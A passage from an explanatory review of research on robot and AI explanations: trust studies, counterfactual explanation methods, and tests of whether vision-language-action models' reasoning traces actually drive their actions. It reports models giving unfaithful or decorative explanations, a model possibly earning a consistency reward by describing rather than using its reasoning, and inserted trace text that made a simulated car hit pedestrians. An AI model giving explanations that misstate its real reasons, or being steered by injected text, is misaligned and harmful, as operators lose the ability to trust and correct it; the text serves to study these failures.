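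The students also trusted the robot least, and followed it most, when it gave no explanations. They rated their trust at 2.99 out of 7 but did what it recommended nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues think trust was low because students followed the robot too readily, got bad results and then blamed it.

### A faulty robot trusted like a perfect one

In the first experiment, without explanations, people rated their trust in the faulty robot at 4.31 and in the perfect one at 6.39. When the robots stated their confidence, the ratings were nearly equal, at 6.15 and 6.18, even though the faulty robot's camera was as broken as before and the questions were about the robot's ability.

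Wang and colleagues acknowledge that extra trust in a faulty robot may look like a problem. They compare it with an older study in which people learned before the task why an automated aid might err, and then trusted it more even though it was unreliable, because the explanation worked as an excuse. Their own explanations came with each recommendation and helped people decide whether to follow it, so they think the faulty robot may have earned the extra trust by being more useful. The two-sensor explanation supports this view because it failed to raise trust, which it should have done if any explanation were enough.

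A trust rating of 6.15 is reasonable if people were rating the whole message, including the stated confidence. A robot that is wrong one time in six but gives some sign of most of its errors is nearly as useful as one that is never wrong. People who had the faulty robot and its stated confidence made the correct decision 91.9% of the time, within two percentage points of the best group with a perfect robot. But the rating is badly calibrated if it applies to the recommendation alone. If the searcher passes on only the word "safe" by radio, or stops listening to the percentage after a few hours, they would be trusting a robot with a broken camera almost completely.

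People who heard a percentage also reported understanding the robot's decision process far better, even though a percentage doesn't explain how the robot reached its decision. The military students got worse at identifying which parts needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that they relied on the number, whereas students without it had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot. A technician who has to fix the robot needs the sensor readings, even if a percentage may be enough for a searcher at a door.

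### Counterfactuals from behaviour trees

Many robots make decisions using a behaviour tree, a branching plan of checks and actions that the software works through repeatedly, rather than a single table of probabilities. Sequence and fallback nodes both run their branches from left to right, but a sequence node stops at the first branch that fails, while a fallback node stops at the first that succeeds.

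The scout might run a small tree of this sort, in which a fallback node has two branches. The left branch is a sequence that checks whether the battery is above 30% and, if it is, drives to the next building. The right branch drives back to base. With the battery at 20%, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to its second branch. The robot turns round in the middle of the street, and the searcher wants to know why.

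One way to answer is to read the tree upwards. LeMasurier et al. (2024) describe earlier work that sorted a tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions, so that a robot could name the larger task it was doing and give details on request. The robot could then tell the searcher that it is driving to reach the base, but not why it gave up on the next building.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for answering "why A and not B?" questions. The robot logs every change in its situation and the result of every node in its behaviour tree. The software turns the tree into a causal model, a network in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. Designers add what they know about the robot's surroundings, such as which quantities influence each other and which ones each node reads or changes.

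When someone asks a question, the software restores the moment from the log, changes one variable, works out the consequences, and checks whether B would have happened. In the scout's case, the check succeeds when the battery is changed to 80%, because the robot then drives on. The battery level is therefore a reason, while the colour of the building is not, since changing it has no effect. If no single change leads to B, the software tries pairs, then larger sets, and stops at the smallest size that works. The answer gives both the reason and its counterfactual, in this case that the robot turned back because the battery was at 20% and would have continued with more than 30%.

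Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs memory exercises. A caregiver asks why it ended the task rather than repeating the sequence of symbols. The robot answers that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. This counterfactual helps because a caregiver in the room can check the frustration estimate. A caregiver who saw that the user was enjoying the exercise would know that the estimate was wrong and could overrule the robot.

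To test the method, Love and colleagues ran a robot's program twice, changing one variable at the start of the second run. They found the first point at which the behaviour differed, asked why, and checked whether the answers included the changed variable. The change affected behaviour in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and the method found the cause in all 687. It also found the cause in all 196 usable runs of the memory exercise, whose tree had 33 nodes and 26 variables. An answer took about half a second on average and never more than 1.3 seconds.

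A perfect score is less surprising than it seems, because the search reruns the same functions that made the decision. Any reason it returns is valid as long as the causal model is right, and in a simulation the researchers know that it is. On a real robot, the model could lack a causal link, and the search would then miss the reasons that depend on it. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which is not guaranteed with physical grippers and wheels. A score of 100% means that the true cause was somewhere on the list. In the memory exercise, lists averaged about ten explanations and ran to as many as 37, which is far too many for someone waiting beside the robot. Love and colleagues recognise the need for filters, but choosing which valid reason to give could mislead the operator even when every candidate is true.

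### Language models that reword stored facts

Both methods so far produce stiff prose, which a language model could polish. Explaining a decision involves two separate tasks, finding the reason and putting it into words. A language model can be used for the wording alone or for both tasks, and the risks of these two uses are very different.

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used the language model only to word the explanations. A robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and the robot left a case to the person whenever it was unsure. After each run, software recorded the number of inspections, how long the run took and how often the robot had been in doubt. These facts went into an ontology, a structured store in which every entry consists of a subject,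 a relation and an object. Logical rules then added comparisons, for example that the robot was in doubt less often with plan X than with plan Y. A run counted as typical if all three of its figures fell within the narrowest range that held at least 68% of the runs.

Another program joined the relevant entries into a narrative, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". A language model with 20 billion parameters then rewrote this text, following a short instruction to make it shorter and easier while keeping the meaning. Its version of the example began, "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y." Over 153 pairs of runs, the model shortened the most detailed narratives from about 1,789 words to 132.

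The language model is instructed to keep to the facts but may not follow that instruction, so its output needs to be checked. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared the two texts by counting the words they had in common, and found similarities between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical counts. That measure cannot detect the most damaging kind of mistake, such as a reversed comparison. "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" contain the same words, so they would score 1. The measure also cannot show whether the roughly 1,650 missing words included a fact the operator needed.

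One explanation ran to 941 words of bullet points and was harder to read than the original. The researchers recommend inspecting the output before using the method elsewhere. They did not test the method with users. Each explanation took 10 to 20 seconds to generate.

Even a perfectly reworded explanation would not tell an operator why the robot behaved as it did. To create variety, the researchers had changed the order in which the person worked and how confident the robot needed to be before it judged a case alone. A run's cost may have reached 3 only because they had set that confidence threshold higher. The explanation compares results soundly, but a person could easily mistake the comparison for a reason. It leaves out the threshold because that was never among the stored facts.

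### Language models that find the reason themselves

The least constrained approach is to give a language model the robot's records and let it answer questions. The records may be only a log, which is the list of messages that the robot's programs write as they work, or they may include other data. *HEXAR*, a 2026 paper discussed below, describes a system called REFLECT that summarises events from the robot's plan, its sound recordings and a map of objects drawn from its camera images. REFLECT checks whether each step of the plan succeeded. If a step failed, it prompts a language model to analyse what went wrong in carrying out the plan. If every step succeeded, it prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan itself.

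People can ask anything in their own words, including questions the programmers did not foresee, but the method does not ensure that the answer matches the decision. The model reads the log afterwards and writes a plausible explanation. This explanation can be right, especially when the log contains an explicit error message. If the log lacks the real cause, the model can still produce an answer in the same form as a correct one. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting is different, because that text may affect what the robot does.

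In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga notes that language models can produce useful explanations from the logs of robots running the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, but that the quality of these explanations is often inconsistent. Scheltinga's remedy is to train the model further while changing only a small share of its parameters.

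Love and colleagues measured how often such a model finds the true cause. They gave two language models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, everything that their own method used in the memory exercise: the tree, the causal assumptions, the full log and some examples of correct explanations. The smaller model named the changed variable in 6% of runs when limited to one reason and in 20% when allowed several. The larger model did so in 45% and 53%. Of the smaller model's 190 usable single-reason answers, 188 referred to something that did not exist in the program, although some were near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement".

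The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. Love and colleagues' method could list dozens of valid reasons and succeeded if the changed variable was among them, whereas a model that gave one valid reason could fail by picking a different one. A fairer measure is how often the models' reasons would have changed the decision, and even the larger model reached no more than 59% on that measure. Both models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, and each had to answer from a single long prompt. Love and colleagues concede that a better-designed system might do better, and the strongest models of 2026 very probably would. Even then, the causal search would still have an advantage for an operator. When it names the battery, it has established that a different battery level would have changed the decision, which a language model may not have done.

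Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the approaches in *HEXAR*, using a household robot that fetches objects, delivers messages and recommends pizzas. Each part of the robot has its own explainer. A fixed template reports when speech has timed out. A causal search explains failed requests for human help, and a language model then smooths the wording. For pizza recommendations, a statistical method called LIME ranks the ingredients by how much they influenced the choice. Language models explain navigation from filtered logs and answer questions about the overall plan. When a person asks a question, a selector first looks for a failed step and calls the explainer for that part. If nothing failed, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

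The researchers compared this arrangement with two others, one of which gave a single language model all the information at once. An explanation counted as accurate only if it named the root cause and contained no false statement. Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, the specialised system was significantly better at identifying the cause and avoiding false information, and it was also faster. All the language models were the same 14-billion-parameter model that had done badly on the memory exercise, so the gain came from giving it a narrower task. The selector's rule could still mislead. If the planner sends the robot to the wrong room and it gets stuck at the door, the failed step is navigation, so the explanation may describe the problem at the door and leave out the planner's mistake.

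### What people make of templates and generated text

Explanations can be tested for their effect on listeners as well as for their accuracy against a program. *Templated vs. Generative*, a user study that Gregory LeMasurier, Christian Tagliamonte and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2024, directly compared templated and generated explanations. Love and colleagues write in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations* that users in the study found the generated ones less understandable and less trustworthy. The study followed up on a system by the same group, which gave a language model a robot's behaviour tree as text, the tree's current state and any assumptions that had turned out to be false, so that it could explain the robot's failures.

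The result goes against the common expectation that people will prefer more natural language. It comes from one system built on the models of its time, so it does not show that templates will always do better. It also reflects how explanations seem to people, who might well rate a correct generated explanation too low or an incorrect template too high.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) used a more useful measure, the number of failures that people diagnosed correctly. Participants watched short animations of a simulated robot failing at a task, then had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. The researchers created 30 failures by combining every object with every cause. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, one for each cause, and then diagnosed more, either with an explanation that the researchers had written by hand or with none. Researchers could compare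 templates with generated text in the same way. However, each simulated failure had a single cause from a short list, and a robot in a real house or street can fail for reasons that are not on the list.

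## Testing whether the stated reason drove the action

The methods described so far explain decisions the robot has already made. Some newer robots generate an explanation before they act. They run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Before each movement, the network produces text about what is in view and what to do next. That text could be what causes the movement, or it could only describe a movement the network would have made anyway. An operator can't tell which by reading it.

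### Robots that write before they move

The first vision-language-action models produced movements directly from an image and an instruction. Language models had become better at hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and Zawalski and colleagues applied this method to robots as "embodied chain-of-thought". *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning trace in which, at every step, the model restates the task, makes a plan, picks the current subtask, describes the next movement and lists the visible objects before it outputs an action. This took about five seconds per step in the paper's simulations.

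Designers accepted the delay because the robots succeeded more often and because a person could read and correct the plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Zawalski's team used a person's feedback to rewrite the trace once per attempt, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

The text a robot generates before acting can influence its movement, but little in the usual design ensures that it does. The part of the network that chooses the movement receives this text along with the images, the instruction and often the robot's recent motion. Developers typically train the network to produce text that resembles example explanations and movement that resembles an expert's, and it may be able to learn both from the images. For example, a red light could cause a self-driving car to generate text saying it will stop for the light,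 and separately cause it to brake. The explanation would look right even though it had no effect on the braking.

### Performance, agreement and cause

A trace can improve a robot's performance, agree with its actions, or cause them. Evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Training a model to write traces might make it drive better even if it doesn't use them when choosing how to move. In the red-light example, the text agrees completely with the braking, but neither affects the other.

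Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that chose the action. They define faithfulness as causal mediation, which means that the scene affects the movement through the text. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (*z*₁), a justification (*z*₂) and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" (*z*₃), and then outputs a path (*a*). If someone overwrites any step, the later steps and the path must change to match. For the last step, the condition is:

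*p*(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*′), *z*₁, *z*₂, *o*) = *p*(*a* | *z*′)

Here *o* is the scene, and "do" means that an experimenter forces the manoeuvre to be *z*′. The scene appears on the left but not on the right, so once the manoeuvre is fixed, nothing in the camera image may change the path. If the experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right.

No safe car could meet this standard if it were taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, so a car needs camera images of the road while it turns. A more sensible requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the camera images determine its exact path.

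Checking mediation requires experiments on the model, which are impractical to run throughout training. Foutter and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, consistency, which a judge can assess by reading the trace and looking at the path. A trace passes only if five links hold: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path. They argue that a faithful model would always pass a perfect judge, but that a model can also pass without using the trace to compute its path, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

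### The fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tree that has fallen across a car's lane. The trace mentions the obstruction, a clear adjacent lane and a dashed line the car may cross, and the car changes lane. Every link is consistent. To test whether the tree was the reason, researchers can remove it from the image and run the model again. The car should then drive straight on. If it still changes lane, something else was responsible, perhaps a habit learned from similar roads, and the explanation was wrong even though it sounded sensible.

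If the car drives straight on when the tree is removed, the tree affected its path, but the trace may not have. The camera image feeds both the trace and the path, so removing the tree could change each of them separately. To test the trace, the experimenter has to leave the tree in place and change the trace to "the lane is clear, keep straight". If the car is faithful to its trace in the strict sense, it will then drive into the tree.

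Which of these experiments matters depends on what the operator wants. An operator who wants to know why the car changed lane needs the explanation to name the real cause, and removing the tree tests whether it does. Editing the trace to correct the car works only if the text itself affects what the car does.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by removing objects from real driving footage. The researchers erased objects that a model's reasoning trace gave as important, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with their shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a vanished car's taillights, and tested 104 to 164 objects per model. Encouragingly, the new traces never treated the missing object as still present,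 but the new path did not always match the new trace. In one scene, the original trace from Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model, described nudging right around a truck. With the truck removed, the new trace described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving comes with better reasoning. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from two versions of Alpamayo, one trained only on demonstrations and one also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The annotator judged whether the two reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the expert's. Reinforcement learning improved the path most reliably where it also improved the text. But it often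 improved the path where both texts misdescribed the scene, and even where the version trained only on demonstrations had the better text.

This evidence is suggestive at most, because dividing 200 samples into categories leaves few in each, and a trace that describes the scene badly can still influence how the car drives.

The team then trained a critic called Pinocchio to assess the five links, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The researchers trained a driving model on American scenes, rewarding it both for accurate paths and for traces that Pinocchio rated consistent, and then tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. In all, 61.4% of its traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's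 and 43.4% for one rewarded for accurate paths alone. The model trained with Pinocchio produced paths about 4% less accurate than those of the accuracy-only model.

Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and also graded the final test, so the model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. A more serious problem for operators is that a model can earn the consistency reward by getting better at describing what it was going to do anyway. Its explanations would then become more convincing and more useful for predicting its actions, without becoming the cause of them.

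Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most with rare dangers, so they used Gemini to add fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

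### Cutting and editing the trace

Another way to test a trace is to cut it short. Duan and colleagues made a simulated robot arm act after only the first part of its reasoning and measured how far that action was from the one it chose after the full trace. A large distance suggests that the missing steps influenced the action. Even with no reasoning, the action was fairly close to the final one, perhaps because the model relied on earlier training that had not involved traces.

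In another test, a faster arm acted on its older reasoning while it was still writing the new text. The delay fell from about 5.0 to 0.7 seconds per step and success rose from 70% to 78%, but the actions generally depended less on the reasoning trace. Someone reading along would also see reasoning about a slightly earlier moment.

However, a trace that stops halfway is an unusual input and might disturb the movement regardless of what the missing words meant. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the car's path, subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it, and expressed the result as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The table gives this share for three models on the same set of real driving events. The last column shows how often the car ended up on the side, left or right, named in its unedited trace.

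| Model | Delete the text | Replace it with dots | Negate the decision | Rewrite the decision wrongly | Went the announced way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 1% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 3% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 18% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means. It still looks the most trustworthy to anyone who only compares its text with its driving, because the two agree 89% of the time. Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to meaning, but the direction stated in its text predicted the side it ended up on no better than chance. This result may be partly an artefact, because the researchers looked only at where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a parked van on a right-hand bend would count as having gone right.

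In the Alpamayo-1.5 row, deleting the trace changed the path no more than rewording it did, while reversing its meaning changed the path considerably. The model apparently didn't need its trace to drive as it normally would, but a wrong trace could still alter its driving. Deleting a trace therefore tests whether the robot needs it, and contradicting a trace tests whether someone can use it to steer the robot.

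Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also found that agreement between stated intentions and actions did not show that the intentions caused the actions, this time in a driving simulator. The stated intentions of ORION, a model trained on data from that simulator, matched its speed changes 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a trace that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road, which shortened the planned path at 82% of steps. This is weak evidence that the model acted on the meaning of the text, because an instruction to accelerate also made the car brake. The trace's words in random order shortened the path at 81% of steps, and the single word "depicts", repeated, did so at 90%, with nearly twice the effect.

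ORION's text thus affects its driving, but the text's meaning has little to do with that effect. This exposes a gap in the argument that a faithful model must be consistent, because that argument assumes that text which causes a movement does so through its meaning.

### The dangerous version of the test

Nguyen and colleagues found that inserting text into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning trace changed the planned path as the text would suggest. Mentioning a car or pedestrian when the road was empty shortened the path, and adding a reason to accelerate lengthened it. After 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, a car whose trace kept mentioning a vehicle ahead had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

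They then put an obstacle on the simulated road and kept inserting a message that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the message, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The message had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, so the text overrode the visual evidence only when that evidence was weak.

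Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text controls the car, its reasons are the real reasons for the car's actions, but a mistaken reason can make the car drive wrongly. Removing that control makes mistakes in the text harmless but leaves the text useless as an explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5. Its researchers gave the model contradictory reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration in the same scenes. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model had camera input or its motion history. The researchers found no measurable influence of the text in any configuration, and they call the reasoning "functionally decorative".

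The unfamiliar simulator could explain part of the conflict. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so artificial images probably impaired its vision and made it rely more on the text, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as an upper bound. But Manalu and colleagues used real footage and still found an effect, about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. The text probably influences this model somewhat, though much less on ordinary roads than the crashes suggest. The results may also conflict because the teams inserted their text in ways that the model handles differently.

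### Choosing a movement that matches the plan

An operator might care more about whether the robot will do what it has announced than about whether the text caused the movement. Software can check this by comparing the planned action with the movement before the robot carries it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a check for a robot arm in *Do What You Say*. They built it because the arm often made the wrong movement, although its plans were usually right. When asked to put soup and butter in a basket, for example, it might correctly plan to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese.

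The model first proposes several movements for the current step of its plan. A simulator predicts how each would turn out, and a separate vision-language model compares the predicted outcomes with the plan. The robot then carries out the movement that fits best. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods.

The check makes the plan a better forecast of what the robot will do, so an operator who sees that the next line of the plan is wrong can stop the arm before it moves. But the check tests only whether a movement matches the plan, not the plan itself, so the robot would also carry out a bad plan more reliably. The check also doesn't make the trace a more accurate account of why the robot chose the soup. In these experiments, the predictions came from copies of the simulated world that the arm was working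 in. A real kitchen has no such copy, so the predictions would be less accurate.

### Two studies of the same robot model

Trinh and colleagues edited the traces of DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes a new trace before every ten small movements. Another team also edited the model's traces, and the two sets of results appear to contradict each other.

Trinh and colleagues used ten simulated tasks set at the same table, with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and other objects. The picture fits every task equally well, so the robot can only work out which one to do from words. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the trace or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times.

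| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | The trace it writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The main result comes from comparing the last two rows, where the instruction was equally wrong. Restoring the correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. The trace therefore did more than repeat what the camera already showed.

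The success rate was still 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points before the run. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the model independently of the inserted trace, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted it. Their method of inserting a trace also duplicated some formatting marks, and they did not measure how that alone affected success.

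Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, left the instruction unchanged and corrected mistakes in the trace. They trained a second model to estimate, as the trace is generated, whether it will turn out correct, and to favour better wording when the estimate is low. In the trace, the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, and that of correct choices of action rose from 69% to 86%. But over 1,509 attempts at simulated tasks, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

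In one example, the trace described the arm as holding the cream cheese when it was not. Karnik and colleagues corrected the claim and the plan that followed from it, but the next movements barely changed. More generally, when the model's own trace stated that the gripper would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the stillness is probably a matter of timing, since the trace can mention a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

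The researchers also replaced the whole reasoning trace in 100 attempts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own trace, 89% with a correct one, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace. These differences are too small to be meaningful, but the results give no sign that the robot needed its reasoning.

### When text steers the robot

The two studies can be reconciled because they changed different things. In Trinh and colleagues' main test, the robot could learn its task only from the trace. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction already specified the task and the cameras showed the gripper, so a corrected sentence about the grasp gave the robot no new information. Text seems to affect a robot's actions when it supplies information that the other inputs lack.

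Trinh and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When the instruction was correct, swapping names in the trace lowered scores by about 19 points on the tasks where only words identify the goal, but by just 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a fixed routine determines most of what to do. They also watched recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove with names swapped in the trace. In two of them, the trace named something on the table, and the arm acted on that object instead of turning on the stove. The arm succeeded in the other three, where the named object was absent. The results for the pedestrians and the stopped car in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator also show text mattering less as the visual evidence gets stronger.

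The content of the text also seems to matter. Trinh and colleagues tried seven ways of corrupting a trace, and swapping the objects did the most damage. A swapped object gives the arm a new target to reach for. But a false statement about whether the arm is holding the object conflicts with the image of the gripper, and the model probably learned from images when to close the fingers.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Karnik and colleagues also falsified the object names in 100 attempts where the instruction was correct, and success rose by one point, with a plausible range from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, success fell by an average of about 8 points across four sets of tasks. Different task versions, different edits or chance could explain the gap.

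Models also differ. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another robot-arm model, GraspVLA, in which the instruction and the trace named different tasks. The robot did the task in the trace 94% of the time and never did the task in the instruction. Training may explain some of the differences. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5, which had gone through reinforcement learning meant to tie its text to its driving. But DeepThinkVLA also had reinforcement learning and still ignored corrections about its grip.

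Karnik and colleagues also applied their correction method to Alpamayo-1.5, and there it helped. In one scene, the model had planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although its own left-turn arrow was yellow. With the correct reason in the trace, the car slowed towards a stop. On 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The uncorrected model had strayed far from the recorded route in these clips, which makes any second attempt look better. But a simpler method, picking the best of four complete traces, had the same advantage and did not change the collision rate, even though it raised the share of correct traces from 76% to 86%.

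The trace has the least independent influence on the robot when the instruction is right and the cameras work, so that is when it is least likely to be the reason for what the robot does. It has the most influence when the other information is missing or weak. An operator can therefore sometimes redirect an arm by editing the name of an object in the trace, but typing that the gripper is empty will probably have little effect.

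### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Language models that don't control robots also explain their answers, and researchers have tested whether reading those explanations helps someone predict what the model will do next. This test is more directly relevant to what an operator needs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw a question and the first model's answer, and then had to guess how the first model would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

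(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 6/20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. They helped most on questions about diabetes, where the average score was 43%, and least on moral dilemmas, where it was 6%.

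A plausible explanation could help a predictor even if it came from a different model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These scored 28% to 33%, and the models' own explanations scored 2 to 4 points higher. This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, though the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

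Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, and most of the larger ones had rates between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

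In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, for example after changing "all birds" to "some birds". The model's explanations improved both groups' predictions, although the size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the question. For the language-model judges, reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than a justification written afterwards. The fact that a robot writes its reasons before it moves is therefore a weak argument for believing them.

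Being able to predict a robot's actions helps an operator see a mistake coming, though it doesn't tell the operator whether the robot is right. Manalu and colleagues' comparison of announced and actual directions is a simple version of the same test for cars. Someone who read "left" or "right" in AutoVLA's traces could have correctly predicted which side the car would end up on about nine times in ten, even though rewriting the decision in those traces did little to change where the car went.

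## Why fluent explanations lead people to accept wrong decisions

Searchers hardly need a robot's explanation when they can look through a window and check whether a building is safe. When they can't check, they tend to judge the decision by its explanation, assuming that a good explanation means a good decision. That assumption is risky with a language model, which can write a good explanation for almost any decision, including a wrong one.

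### Judging the reason instead of the decision

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered these questions correctly. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model, and then gave their own. Theta was wrong half the time. The researchers created its explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct or why the wrong answer was correct, and ChatGPT supplied a paragraph in both cases.

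Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation and no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. The explanations also reduced the share of participants who would have asked a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Their 301 participants each read answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, people who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one 59% or 60% of the time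 (a *d′* of only about 0.3), where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". They were also much more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not. The researchers had told the model how sure to sound, so this wording was uninformative by design.

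Neither team varied how fluent the explanations were. But a language model writes as fluently about a wrong answer as about a right one, so fluency can't help anyone tell the two apart.

### Wrong decisions and false reasons

Suppose a robot arm on a casting line rejects a part and reports a hairline crack near the rim. If the part is sound, an operator who believes the report scraps a good part. Now suppose the part is cracked, but the arm rejected it because it was darker than most. The decision is right and does no immediate harm, but the stated reason is false. When a batch of paler castings arrives, the arm lets cracked parts through, and the operator, who thinks the arm detects cracks, sees no need to check.

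Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also distinguish wrong predictions from unfaithful explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision is less dangerous than an unfaithful one, because if the arm rejected a sound part for being too dark, an operator told that reason would know to look again.

Experiments that count how often people accept wrong answers measure only the immediate harm. To detect the later harm, researchers have to ask people to predict what the system will do next, as Hong and Roth did.

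People often believe that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described its process at least somewhat faithfully. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

A false explanation may also be hard to notice. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions came in eleven styles, some without explanations. For two of the styles, the researchers told the model to give a false explanation. Average trust was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles when people rated the suggestions one at a time, but they ranked those with false explanations lower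 when they compared suggestions side by side.

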